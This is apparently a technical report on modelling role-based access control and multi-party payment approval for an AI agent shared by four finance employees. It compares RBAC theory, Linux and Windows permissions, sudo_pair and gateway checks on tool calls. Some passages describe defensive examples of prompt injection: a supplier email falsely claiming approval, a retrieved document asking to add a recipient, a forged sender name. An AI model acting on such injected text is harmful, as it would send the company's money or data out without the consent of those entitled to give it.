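# Modelling role-based access control and multi-party authorisation for AI agents that act for several people

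## Principals, roles and approvals, and an agent shared by four people

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which resources, and how. Much of its theory was developed between the 1970s and the 1990s and assumed a person at a terminal running a program that did one known job. That assumption fits an AI agent in a shared workspace poorly. Several colleagues with different permissions instruct the agent in one channel, a language model chooses the operations to carry out their instructions, and some of those operations need the agreement of more than one colleague. A designer who wants rules for such an agent needs an authorisation model, a formal description of who may do what, for whom and with whose consent, and nearly all the parts of such a model predate AI agents.

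### The access matrix and the principal

The simplest authorisation model is a table, which Lampson (1971) described in *Protection* as an access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, Lampson's word for a context in which a program runs with certain powers. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists the domain's rights over the object, such as "read", "write" or "owner", and an empty cell means no access. In Lampson's example, one domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems rarely store the whole table. Instead, they store either an access control list with each object, which names those who may use it, or capabilities with each domain, which are unforgeable tickets for the objects it may use.

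When a person opens a file, a process, which is a running program, does it for them, and someone has to answer for what the process does. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the word "principal" for the entity accountable for a process's activities, and attached permissions to principals. Principals need not match people one to one. Someone who looks after valuable data might log in as a second principal, with no access to that data, when doing unrelated work. Saltzer and Schroeder also imagined a database that only a committee may change, with a principal that no member could use alone. For agents, the definition has to be slightly wider and cover any person, organisation, agent or service that can hold authority and to which a system attributes actions.

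That attribution has to come from a source the sender cannot tamper with. In Lampson's example, process 6389 sends another process the message 31, 45, 9, and the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9 because the system puts the sender's number in front. The sender cannot change the number, and knowing it does not help anyone else impersonate the process. In a chat channel, the equivalent is the account name that the chat service attaches to each message. Anyone in the channel could type "this is Bob, go ahead", so that text does not establish who sent the message.

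### Role-based access control

A matrix with a row for every employee is tedious to maintain because each job change means finding and editing many cells. Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a named job function, the role, between people and permissions. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues set out a formal framework for the idea, in four versions, in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). Sandhu calls this family RBAC96 in *Role-based Access Control* (1998).

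The base version, RBAC0, has users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user is a human being, although Sandhu and colleagues said the concept could be extended to include "intelligent autonomous agents". A permission approves a particular kind of access to one or more objects, and cannot deny access. Operations can be as specific as the application needs. For example, a role may have the right to credit an account but not to debit it, even though, as Sandhu points out, both operations require read and write access to the same underlying file. A role links a set of users to a set of permissions, whereas a user group in most systems is only a set of users.

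Two relations carry the whole scheme. User assignment, UA, is a set of pairs that link users to roles, and permission assignment, PA, is a set of pairs that link permissions to roles. Both are many-to-many. A session belongs to exactly one user for as long as it lasts, and within it the user switches on some or all of the roles that he or she holds. This is role activation, and it lets a person with a powerful role leave it off until a task calls for it. In symbols, for a session s:

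- roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }
- permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the decision rule as a function called CheckAccess. The system allows a request if and only if at least one of the session's active roles holds the permission. A role that someone holds but has not activated therefore grants no permissions until it is activated. More importantly for shared agents, one active role with the permission is enough for the system to allow the request without anyone else's approval.

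RBAC1 adds role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. In a hospital, a physician inherits the permissions of a health-care provider, and a primary-care physician inherits the permissions of both. The hierarchy is a partial order, so two different roles cannot inherit from each other. RBAC2 adds constraints, which are tests that a configuration must pass before the system accepts it. A constraint can make two roles mutually exclusive, cap the number of people in a role, or require membership of one role before another. RBAC3 combines hierarchies and constraints.

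Role inheritance can conflict with mutual exclusion when a supervisor's role inherits from two roles that exclude each other. Sandhu and colleagues thought this acceptable in some organisations and left the question open. In 1999 Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn ruled it out in *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet*. From this rule they proved that once any two roles exclude each other, no role with a member can contain all the others, so their model does not allow a superuser. A company that gives its agent a single account with everybody's permissions creates something very close to a superuser.

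Constraints on people also depend on how user identifiers are assigned outside the software. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation and head-count rules break down if one person has two identifiers, because the system counts that person as two. They also regarded control over sequences of steps, such as those a purchase requisition must pass through before it becomes a purchase order, as outside the scope of RBAC and a job for a further mechanism built on top of it.

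### Consent from more than one person

Multi-party authorisation is a rule that an action runs only after a stated number or combination of principals has agreed to it. Formally, it is a condition on the set C of principals who have agreed to one particular action. A k-of-n rule requires |C ∩ E| ≥ k, where E is a set of n eligible principals. Another rule might require one person from each of two roles, so that C must contain some x who holds the first role and some y who holds the second, with x ≠ y. Without the condition x ≠ y, someone who held both roles could satisfy the rule alone.

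Multi-party authorisation descends from separation of privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. They argued that a lock that takes two keys is more robust than a lock that takes one, and credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Different people, organisations or programs can look after the two keys, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. The principle covers any access that depends on two or more conditions, and in multi-party authorisation those conditions are the consents of principals. Like the two-key lock, multi-party authorisation assumes that the people who consent judge separately, because an approver who agrees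 to whatever a colleague has already agreed to adds little protection.

Separation of duty is a different rule, though the two are often used together. It forbids any one person from performing both steps in certain pairs, such as drafting a payment and releasing it. In RBAC it is usually a constraint on roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a static version as a set of roles and a number n of at least two, where no user may hold n or more roles from the set. For instance, an organisation might bar anyone from holding three or more of its four purchasing roles. The dynamic version lets people hold the roles but restricts which ones they may activate together. A bank can let an employee be both cashier and cashier supervisor, provided they close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before activating the supervisor role.

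Separation of duties and dual authorisation can each hold without the other. If a clerk drafts a payment and one manager releases it, the duties are separate, but the release needs only one person's agreement. If two managers must agree to a release and one of them drafted the payment, the release has two consents, but the duties are not separate. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists the two as distinct controls. Under dual authorisation, a command needs the approval of two authorised individuals before it executes. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of requiring a second approval where safety demands an immediate response. The separation of duties control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, aims to reduce the risk of malevolent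 activity "without collusion". NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so a check inside one application may miss them.

### How an agent works

In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls on behalf of principals. A tool call is a request to run a named operation with given arguments, for example draft_payment with a supplier, an amount and an account number. The program gives the language model the conversation so far and a list of available operations, and the language model produces either a reply or a tool call. If it produces a call, the tool gateway, which is software outside the language model, checks the call and then runs or refuses it. The program adds the result to the language model's input, and the cycle repeats until the language model produces a final reply. Each step therefore depends on what earlier steps returned,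 such as a ledger entry, an error message or a sentence in a supplier's email. An ordinary payroll program has a fixed set of steps that an administrator can read beforehand and match with permissions. With an agent, the administrator can fix which calls are permissible and under what conditions, but cannot know in advance which of them the language model will choose.

### The finance channel

Suppose a company runs one agent in a channel that four employees share. Alice is a clerk, Bob and Dana are approvers, and Carol is an engineer. Six permissions cover everything the agent can do for them.

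| Permission | What it allows | Alice (clerk) | Bob (approver) | Dana (approver) | Carol (engineer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | Read the company's accounts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| draft_payment | Prepare a payment without sending it | yes | no | no | no |
| read_payroll | Read salary records | no | yes | yes | no |
| release_payment | Send a drafted payment to the bank | no | yes | yes | no |
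| read_logs | Read the records that the servers keep | no | no | no | yes |
| restart_service | Stop and restart a running service | no | no | no | yes |

In addition to the rules in the table, a payment over 10,000 euros needs two approvers, neither of whom drafted it. Requiring two approvers is multi-party authorisation, currently two of two, and excluding anyone who drafted the payment is separation of duty.

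The table is an access matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and at this size roles save no work. The 1999 paper by Ferraiolo and colleagues shows that, for each job, linking people directly to permissions takes (number of people) × (number of permissions) entries, while using a role takes (number of people) + (number of permissions). Here, direct links take ten entries and roles take eleven, four to assign people to roles and seven to give the roles their permissions. With a third approver, direct links take thirteen entries and roles take twelve, and the gap widens with every further approver.

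The second half of the payment rule matters only when an approver can also draft, as happens when Alice goes on holiday and Dana takes over the clerk's role as well as her own. If Dana drafts a payment of 14,000 euros, she may not approve it, which leaves Bob as the only eligible approver, and the payment cannot go out. Dynamic separation of duty would not have caught the conflict, because Dana could draft as a clerk in the morning, drop that role, and release as an approver in the afternoon without having both roles active at once. The rule depends on the history of each payment, which RBAC sessions do not record.

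The agent's position is more unusual than Dana's. Its program must be able to run all six operations to serve all four people, which is more than any one of them may do. A conversation in this channel may also have four users, although an RBAC session allows only one throughout.

Alice writes in the channel that the roofing firm's invoice for 14,000 euros is due and asks the agent to pay it. Bob adds that it should go out today. The system has to determine who is asking, whose authority counts and who else must agree. Alice made the request, but Bob has changed it, and he has permissions that she lacks. Alice's authority covers reading the ledger and drafting the payment but not releasing it, even though the agent is technically able to call release_payment. If the language model reads Bob's remark as an instruction to release the payment, the system has to decide whether his authority now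 applies to a task that Alice began. Bob's approval would have been enough for 9,000 euros, but a payment of 14,000 euros also needs Dana's, and it is unclear whether Bob's remark was an approval.

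## What operating-system permissions can and cannot express

The company could enforce some of the channel's rules with the permission system already on the computer that runs the finance agent. Ordinary Linux permissions can express the whole table of who may do what, but they cannot express the payment rule, and they are much less useful once one program acts for all four people.

### How Linux decides whether a program may open a file

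Programs have to go through the kernel, the central part of the operating system, to reach a file or the network. To decide whether a process may use a file, the kernel compares the process's identity numbers with the owner, group and permissions stored for the file. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* (2025) lists a process's identity numbers. The real user ID records who owns the process, and the effective user ID determines what it may do with shared resources such as message queues. For files, Linux uses a separate filesystem user ID, which normally has the same value as the effective one. Each of these has a group counterpart, and a process can also have up to 65,536 supplementary groups. A new process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, so if Alice logs in and starts a spreadsheet program, it runs with her user ID and all of her groups.

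Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, arranged as three sets of read, write and execute. According to the manual page *path_resolution(7)* (2026), the kernel checks only one set. It uses the first set if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, and the second if any of the process's groups matches the file's group. Otherwise it uses the third set, which covers everyone else. Because the kernel does not combine the sets, an owner who removes her own read permission cannot read the file, even if the third set lets everyone else read it.

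Nine bits leave room for only one group, so Linux also supports access control lists, which can name further users and groups. Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, describes how they work. Suppose the company keeps its ledger in a file that belongs to an account called finance and gives the file this list:

```
user::rw-
group::---
group:clerks:r--
group:approvers:r--
mask::r--
other::---
```

The first line applies to the file's owner, the second to the file's own group and the last to anyone whom no other line covers. The mask is a ceiling on what the group lines can grant, and it would also cap any lines for named users. When a program that Alice started tries to read the ledger, the kernel works through the list in order:

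1. It compares the program's user ID with the file's owner. Alice is not finance, so the check continues.
2. It looks for a line that names Alice as a user, and finds none.
3. It looks for lines that match any of the program's groups. The line for clerks matches and includes read, as does the mask, so the kernel allows the request.

A program that Carol started matches no group line. The kernel falls through to "other", which grants nothing, and refuses the request.

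The third step can be written as a formula. Let G be the process's groups, L the groups on the list and R the permissions that the process requests. If G and L have any group in common, the kernel allows the request if and only if

- there is some g ∈ G ∩ L such that R ⊆ perms(g) ∩ mask.

Membership in one permitted group is enough for access. If Dana belongs to both clerks and approvers, either membership lets her read the ledger, and the kernel does not count how many groups matched. An access list cannot express a rule that two approvers must agree, because it has no field for the number of people required.

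Windows differs by combining the rights from all matching entries, according to Microsoft's *Interaction Between Threads and Securable Objects*, so a person can get read access through a group and write access through an entry in her own name. On Linux, belonging to a group can occasionally reduce access, because a process that matches a group entry is never checked against the "other" entry, which might have granted more. Gruenbacher calls using groups to restrict access bad practice, since certain helper programs let a process drop its supplementary groups and escape the restriction.

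File permissions place almost no limit on the superuser, root. Linux has a separate privilege for overriding them, but a process with filesystem user ID 0 has that privilege automatically. If a company runs its agent as root, file permissions barely restrict the agent, however the company sets them.

### Roles as groups

For the simplest kind of RBAC, roles are equivalent to groups. In *Comparing Simple Role Based Access Control Models and Access Control Lists*, Barkley (1997) compared RBAC without role activation to an access-list system that accepts only groups as entries, and showed that administrators can describe the same policies in both. The proof turns each role into a group with the same members and permissions, or each group into a matching role.

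For the finance channel, the groups are clerks (Alice), approvers (Bob and Dana) and engineers (Carol). Each operation that involves more than reading a file becomes a small program, and permission to execute the program counts as permission to perform the operation.

| Permission | What the access list protects | Groups on the list |
|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | Reading the ledger file | clerks, approvers |
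| draft_payment | Executing the program draft-payment | clerks |
| read_payroll | Reading the payroll file | approvers |
| release_payment | Executing the program release-payment | approvers |
| read_logs | Reading the log files | engineers |
| restart_service | Executing the program restart-service | engineers |

The release program needs the company's bank key, which Bob should not be able to read. Unix has a set-user-ID bit for such cases. It makes a program run with the effective user ID of the account that owns the program file, whoever starts it. If release-payment belongs to an account that can read the key, Bob can run the program without access to the key.

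This encoding needs access lists. Barkley notes that the older permission bits have limited flexibility in linking groups to files. With bits alone, the ledger could have only one group, so the administrator would have to create a group of ledger readers and update it whenever the clerks or approvers changed.

All six permissions now work, but an administrator has no list of everything an approver may do. *Roles Versus Groups* (Sandhu, 1996) summarises a workshop where researchers tried to settle how roles differ from groups. They could not agree whether a role collects only permissions or both users and permissions, but under either definition a role's permissions should be easy to list. A group's members are easy to list, but its permissions are scattered across the access lists of every file on the machine.

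In 1998 Hua and Osborn, in *Modeling UNIX Access Control with a Role Graph*, gathered the scattered permissions on a university department's research network with more than 200 users. They examined only home directories, since other people normally cannot reach anything inside a home directory without execute permission on it. For each Unix group, their program collected the group and "other" permissions on the members' home directories and treated the collection as a role. It merged roles with identical permissions, then linked two roles wherever one's permissions included all of the other's. The graph helped to find oddities, such as an undergraduate's home directory with write permission turned on. The program could not work out suitable names for the roles, because permission bits do not record what job a group stands for, so it numbered them. The experiment left out system programs and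 links between files. It also went only from permissions to roles, though Hua and Osborn hoped eventually to go the other way too.

Groups also lack role activation. Barkley points out that a member of a group is a member in every session. While Dana covers for Alice, every program she starts can both draft and release payments, including one she opens only to look at the ledger. Barkley thought that Windows NT could support activation if Microsoft changed the logon process to put only the active groups into each session's credentials.

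An administration tool can enforce some constraints before any change reaches the kernel. For example, it can refuse to put one person in both clerks and approvers, or cap the number of approvers. Constraints on which roles a person uses at the same time are harder to enforce. Barkley's example is a bank teller who also holds an account at the bank and must not act in both capacities at once. If the teller can open one window as a teller and another as an account holder, the constraint achieves little. The bank could allow each person only one session, or keep the active roles the same across all of a person's sessions. Barkley expected the second option to slow down any Windows NT network that was not small, because it meant finding and updating that person's processes on every server.

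Operating-system permissions cannot express limits on a program's arguments. Execute permission on release-payment is the same whether the payment is for 9,000 euros or 14,000. Barkley's equivalence does not help, because it assumes that both systems can represent the same individual permissions, and "release up to 10,000 euros" is not a combination of read, write and execute. The company could write a second program for large payments and give it a stricter access list, but the programs, not the kernel, would then check the amounts.

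### Roles as accounts

Role accounts can express some of what groups cannot. Faden (1999), in *RBAC in UNIX Administration*, describes prototypes for Solaris and Trusted Solaris, two versions of Sun Microsystems' Unix, in which each role is a special shared account. Faden wanted to divide up the powers of root, since even setting the system date required full access to the machine. Users cannot log in directly as a role, so they log in under their own names and then assume the role, for instance with the su command. The system authenticates the role, typically with a password, and checks that an administrator has assigned it to that user.

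The system now keeps each role's permissions in one place. Each role has one or more execution profiles, which list the commands it may run and the user and group IDs that each command runs with. The role's command shell blocks any command not listed. The system also supports role activation, because assuming a role is a separate step, and the role's rights replace the user's own instead of adding to them. It keeps the audit ID of the person who assumed the role, so its records can show that Bob released a payment even though the process ran as the approver account.

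Faden's treatment of constraints is more limited. Administrators can cap how many people hold a role and declare two roles mutually exclusive, and the system can check these limits when someone assumes a role. But single sign-on can extend a role's credentials from the machine where it was authenticated to other machines, so Faden concluded that limits on active roles were "not very useful on networked systems" andfully supported only static limits on who may hold a role. A static ban on holding both roles would stop Dana from covering for Alice, and without the ban she could release her own drafts.

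A profile identifies a command, not a sum of money, so it still cannot express the 10,000-euro threshold. Faden's design lets an application add the threshold. The kernel checks privileges, which let a process override a standard security rule, while applications check authorisations, which are named rights they look up in a database for each user or role. A payments application could define a separate authorisation for large payments, but it would have to read the amount and make the check itself, and one person with the authorisation could still release a large payment alone.

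### One process for four people

Both encodings assume that people start their own programs. The finance agent is a single process with one effective user ID, and it takes messages from all four colleagues. If it runs under its own account, that account has to be in the clerks, approvers and engineers groups for the agent to do its job. The kernel then permits all six operations regardless of who asked for them, so Alice can use the agent to get payroll figures that she could not open herself.

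Programs that serve many users can address this by changing identity for each request. Linux keeps separate user and group credentials for each thread, a strand of execution within a process, although the standard thread library copies any change to all of a process's threads. On Windows, a thread can impersonate a user, and the system then checks access against that user's credentials, as described in Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*. An agent program could take on Alice's identity when it makes calls for her, and Carol's when it makes calls for Carol. This is a good defence when each call has one clear requester. But the program must be able to become any of the four people, and the kernel cannot check that it chose the right one. No single user ID is correct for the roofing invoice, which Alice asked the agent to pay and Bob told it to pay today. Access-control theory has compound principals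 for combinations such as "Alice and Bob", but the ID fields on a Linux process cannot hold one.

The kernel also cannot check the details of an action that an agent takes through a web service. Hua and Osborn could reason that controlling files meant controlling software and data, because everything readable or executable on a Unix system was in a file. When an agent releases a payment through a web service, its program opens a network connection and writes encrypted bytes to it. The kernel can control whether the program connects to that service, but drafting and releasing probably use the same service, and the operation's name, the supplier and the amount are all inside the encrypted message. The separate programs in the table avoid this problem only if the agent has no other way to reach the payments service. A rule about amounts therefore has to run in software that can read the tool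 call's arguments, such as the tool gateway.

Permission bits also hold no record of past consent. If Bob approves the 14,000-euro payment at ten o'clock, the access list for release-payment does not change, and the kernel makes the same access decision at eleven as it did at nine. The file system can store such a record, however. Each payment could have its own directory, where Bob and Dana each approve by creating a file from their own accounts. The kernel sets a new file's owner from the identity of the process that created it, so Bob cannot create a file in Dana's name. Hua and Osborn explain that a directory's sticky bit bars users from deleting or renaming files that belong to others, so setting it would also stop Bob from removing Dana's approval. These files would form a reasonable log of consents, but another program would still have to count them, compare their owners with the person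 who drafted the payment and check that nobody had changed the payment in the meantime.

An administrator might try to solve the identity problem by creating an account for each set of people the agent could be serving. The process would run as "Alice" for a request from Alice alone and as "Alice and Bob" for one that both had shaped. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of n people, so the four people in the finance channel would need 15 accounts, and 20 people would need 1,048,575. The company could create accounts only as it needed them, or create one for each combination of roles, which would reduce the finance channel's 15 to seven. But the payment rule depends on telling Bob and Dana apart, and accounts based on roles would not do that.

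### Requiring two permissions at once

Nested directories are an exception to the rule that one group is enough. To open a file, a process needs search permission on every directory along the path. An administrator could create one group for Bob and one for Dana, then put release-payment inside two nested directories, one searchable only by Bob's group and the other only by Dana's. Only a process in both groups could then run it by that path.

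A process that belongs to two groups gains everything that either group allows. A process in both clerks and engineers can reach a file that requires both groups, but it can also read the ledger as a clerk and restart services as an engineer. Group membership does not show that Bob and Dana agreed to a particular payment. The protection also depends on the path used to reach the file. Hua and Osborn warned that a link to the same file from another directory lets people reach it without passing through the protected directory, provided the file's own permissions allow them to use it.

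Windows can compute an intersection of permissions with a restricted token, which is a set of process credentials with a second, restricting list of identities attached. The system checks access once with the normal identities and once with the restricting list, and grants it "only if both access checks allow" the request, according to Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens*. If Bob's token carries the clerks group as its restricting list, a process with that token has exactly the permissions that Alice and Bob share. It can read the ledger, which both approvers and clerks may do, but it cannot read payroll, draft a payment or release one. A third person is a problem because a token has only one restricting list, and any entry in it that grants access is enough to pass the second check. Adding Carol's group therefore widens what the process may do, when the intersection for three people should be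 narrower. An intersection would also be wrong for paying the invoice, since neither Alice nor Bob can both draft and release.

Windows access lists can also contain entries that deny access. The system reads a list in order and stops at the first denial that applies to the process. An administrator could put a denial for engineers at the top of the ledger's list, and any process that carried both Alice's and Carol's groups would then be unable to read the ledger. This approach fails when one person legitimately has two jobs. A denial for approvers on draft-payment would stop Dana from drafting payments while she covers for Alice.

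SELinux, an additional set of access rules inside the Linux kernel, does have roles. It labels each process with a user, a role and a type, and its policy specifies which types a role may enter and what each type may do to files, network connections and other objects. The sudo command, which runs a program under another account, can also select the program's SELinux role, as *sudo_plugin(5)* documents. This gives Linux a form of role activation and a readable policy for each role. However, a process has only one role at a time, so its label cannot represent a joint request from a clerk and an approver. The kernel's SELinux checks also cover only the network connection, not the amount in a payment message.

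### A second person in sudo

Linux administrators sometimes need two people for one action. The payments company Square wrote *sudo_pair*, a sudo plugin that makes a second person approve and watch a privileged session. Square wanted it for systems that manage internal access, store accounting ledgers or move money.

When Bob uses sudo to run a program as the payments account, the plugin pauses and creates a socket (a file-like channel between programs) owned by that account. Only someone who can write as the payments account can connect to the socket, so an approver must also have the right to use sudo for that account. Dana runs an approval script, which checks that she and Bob are different people. She sees the command and types "y" to let it start. She then watches the session, and closing the socket ends it. The plugin does not allow Bob to pipe data into the session, because a command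 could then receive instructions that Dana would never see.

Square put the second approval in sudo because the kernel's permission check cannot accommodate it. That check takes one process's identity and the permissions stored for one object, and returns an answer at once. It cannot suspend a file request while a colleague reads it, and the process has no field for the colleague's name. Sudo is a privileged program that can wait for an answer before it starts anything. The kernel still guards the socket, but after Dana agrees, it handles the new process like any other process of the payments account. Someone using sudo_pair can switch to a new user or a new group, but not both at once, a limit that Square attributes to the file permission scheme of POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow.

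Sudo also has a general interface for approval plugins, which run after the ordinary policy check has accepted a command. If an administrator loads several, all must succeed. Sudo can therefore require several approvals together, which access lists cannot express, but again the check runs in a program outside the kernel.

sudo_pair comes close to what the finance channel needs. If Bob starts the release and Dana approves it, two approvers have taken part. But the script compares the approver with the person who started the session, not the person who drafted the payment, so it would accept Dana's approval of a payment she drafted that morning. If the agent started the session under its own account, any approver would be a different user, so one human approval would be enough to release 14,000 euros. Root is always exempt, and administrators can exempt other groups so that on-call engineers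 can respond to an outage without finding a partner.

### Accounts and containers for agents

Microsoft has built separate identities for agents into Windows. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced agent accounts, which are standard Windows accounts for agents that act on a user's behalf. The feature was off by default. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025) described an agent workspace, then in private preview, where Windows attributes every action to an agent identity separate from the user's. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, ordinary access control lists limit what the agent can open, and the agent's access appears in a folder's normal settings. The first preview ran the workspace in a separate Windows session, which Microsoft considered more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine.

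According to a forum guide, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, turning the feature on gives agents default read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. Agent accounts can also use any folder that is open to all authenticated users. In an office where colleagues share files through such a folder, giving the agent a separate account would not keep it out of the folder.

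Containers offer tighter limits. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented Microsoft Execution Containers, which are meant to let agents work without the full authority of the user's session. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes options ranging from process or session isolation to planned Linux containers and very small virtual machines. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported that the containers became generally available on Windows 11 in October. In November, Hale's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* (2026) reported that an agent can also have its own Cloud PC, a Windows computer that runs in Microsoft's data centres.

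A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that the work requires, and Windows enforces the list from outside the agent. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's code but may only read the production server's configuration. If the agent tries to change the configuration as a shortcut, the container is designed to block the write.

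An agent can benefit from containers without having a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which the agent runs in the user's own session, Windows can tag the agent's processes so that its actions are identifiable, and tool calls can run inside containers. All these arrangements separate an agent from a person. With a shared agent, Alice's requests must also be kept apart from Bob's, and a single agent identity does not do that. The company could start a separate container for each requester, so that code the agent runs for Carol could reach the logs but not the ledger. The container still could not distinguish a draft from a release if both go to the same payments service.

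The operating system is good at setting a hard limit on a program whose behaviour nobody can predict. The company can run the language model's side of the agent under an account that cannot open the ledger, the payroll file or the bank key, and run the tool gateway under another account that can. If a supplier's email causes the language model to write code that tries to read the bank key, the kernel blocks the attempt because the agent's account is not on the key's access list. The agent therefore has to send every payment through the gateway, which can read the amount, look up who drafted the payment and check for approvals from Bob and Dana.

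## Listing the principals and defining roles over tool calls

A gateway that checks a payment for approvals needs a record of whose approvals count. The designer therefore first lists the principals and then what each may do. Both lists should be stored where nobody can change them by typing in the channel.

### The principals

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts a language-model participant as a principal if the system can attribute contributions to it individually. By that test, the finance channel has principals besides its four employees.

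| Principal | In the finance channel | What the system must authenticate |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Alice, when she asks the agent to pay the roofing invoice | The account that sent the message, and that account's current roles |
| Other people present | Bob, Dana and Carol | Who belongs to the channel at that moment |
| Resource owner | The head of finance for the ledger, payroll and payments; the head of engineering for logs and services | The owner's entry in the company's register of resources |
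| Organisation that runs the agent | The company | The source of the agent's settings and of company-wide rules |
| Agent | The finance agent | Its own credential |
| Sub-agent | A second agent that the finance agent starts to compare invoices with the ledger | Its own identifier, the agent that started it and the request it serves |

The requester is whoever gave the current instruction, so Bob is the requester when he asks for something. A resource owner decides who can see a resource, such as the payroll, even if the owner never visits the channel. The organisation sets rules that no employee can waive, such as the 10,000-euro threshold.

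The roofing firm is not in the table because it has no authority over the company's money, even though its invoice will reach the language model and may affect what the agent does. It helps to write this down, because an agent's input contains a lot of text by people with no authority.

The agent can learn from text what Alice wants, which supplier she means and how urgent the request is. Her identity and roles, who owns a resource and whether an approval exists have to come from authenticated records. Even if Carol truthfully writes that she became an approver this morning, the gateway should check the company directory, because a false claim would look the same.

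### Keeping the sender attached to the message

Most APIs for chat-based language models label each message with one of a few roles. Typically, "system" marks the developer's instructions, "user" marks what a person typed, "assistant" marks the model's replies and "tool" marks the results of tool calls. These labels are unrelated to roles in RBAC and grant no permissions. They suit a conversation between one person and one assistant, but in a shared channel, messages from Alice, Bob, Dana and Carol all arrive as "user".

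Developers often work around this by putting the sender's name at the start of each message. The name helps the language model follow the conversation, but Carol could forge it by typing Bob's name and an approval on the second line of her message. Some interfaces put the name in a separate field, which a sender cannot forge from inside a message, but the language model can still confuse two speakers when it composes a tool call.

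The agent program should therefore keep a record of each message outside the conversation:

```
message:   M-482
account:   U-1007 (Alice)   from the chat service
channel:   finance          from the chat service
roles:     clerk            from the company directory
text:      The roofing firm's invoice for 14,000 euros is due ...
```

When Alice's message, recorded as M-482, starts the agent's cycle of tool calls, the program attaches that number to every call in the cycle. The language model does not set the number and cannot change it. When the gateway receives a draft_payment call, it looks up M-482 and finds Alice's account. Bob's remark about paying today gets its own record, M-483. If the program adds his remark to the work already under way, later calls should carry both numbers, because both messages may have influenced them.

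Ordinary features of chat software can still make the record unreliable. People can often change their display names, so the record should include the account number. They can also edit old messages, so the program should keep the original text and treat an edit as a new message. If Carol forwards something that Bob wrote elsewhere, the record should list Carol as the sender. A company that skips this work usually discovers the problem during an investigation, when its log identifies the person who requested a payment only as "user" and any of four people could have sent the request.

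*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that decisions about its actions can take the source into account. The paper is a draft that invites comments on a possible NIST project and sets no rules.

### Why a document cannot authorise a payment

Agents need to act on what they read, so a ban on outside influence would make them useless. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates influence over a decision from the authority to make it. In its example, a user allows an assistant to send a report to a partner organisation's contact, and a trusted directory supplies the contact's name. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in someone else. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory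 identifies a recipient the user already allowed, while the instruction would add one the user did not. The assistant needs suitable evidence to make a choice within the user's permission, and approval from a source with the right authority to go beyond it.

The roofing firm's invoice can supply the amount and due date for a draft. If the sender writes in the covering email that Dana has already approved the payment, the gateway should ignore the claim and look for an approval from Dana's account.

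Restricting the form of an answer does not solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A "yes" could still lead to confidential data leaving the organisation. Similarly, if an agent reduces each supplier's email to a few fixed fields and one of them is "approved", a supplier can fill it in.

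A principal can authorise an agent in advance to respond to documents in certain ways. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a manager's task list, whose instructions an agent may follow within a bounded set of actions. The head of finance could let the agent draft a payment for any invoice under 500 euros from a registered supplier. Each such invoice would trigger a draft, but the authority to make it would come from the head of finance.

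This distinction limits the damage a document can do, but the agent can still make bad choices. A convincing false invoice could lead it to draft a payment that Alice is entitled to request. The request would pass the gateway's permission check, and the company would depend on an approver to notice that the invoice was for a roof repair that never happened.

### Permissions over tool calls

The list of operations that the program gives the language model shows what the agent can call. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this from authorisation, which determines what it may do. An authorisation model for an agent needs permissions with three parts: an operation o, a set of resources R and a condition φ on the arguments. If a tool call names the operation o′ with arguments a, a permission (o, R, φ) covers the call if and only if

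- o′ = o, resource(a) ∈ R, and φ(a) is true.

The function resource(a) determines what the call would reach. For restart_service, it can read the service's name from the arguments. Other operations are harder. For example, a call to read_logs might return salary figures if the payroll server writes them to its logs, and Carol would then see data she is not allowed to get through read_payroll. The designer can remove that server from R or stop it from logging salaries.

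Conditions on arguments can cover more than amounts. Fraudsters often steal a supplier's payment by emailing new bank details, so the condition on draft_payment should require the account number to match the company's supplier register. If the language model copies a fraudulent number from an email, the gateway will then refuse the call. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks both which tools an agent may use and where sensitive argument values come from.

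These limits have to survive the journey to the service that performs the action. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to one person, and the system records this correctly. It then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and would deliver anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

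- α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

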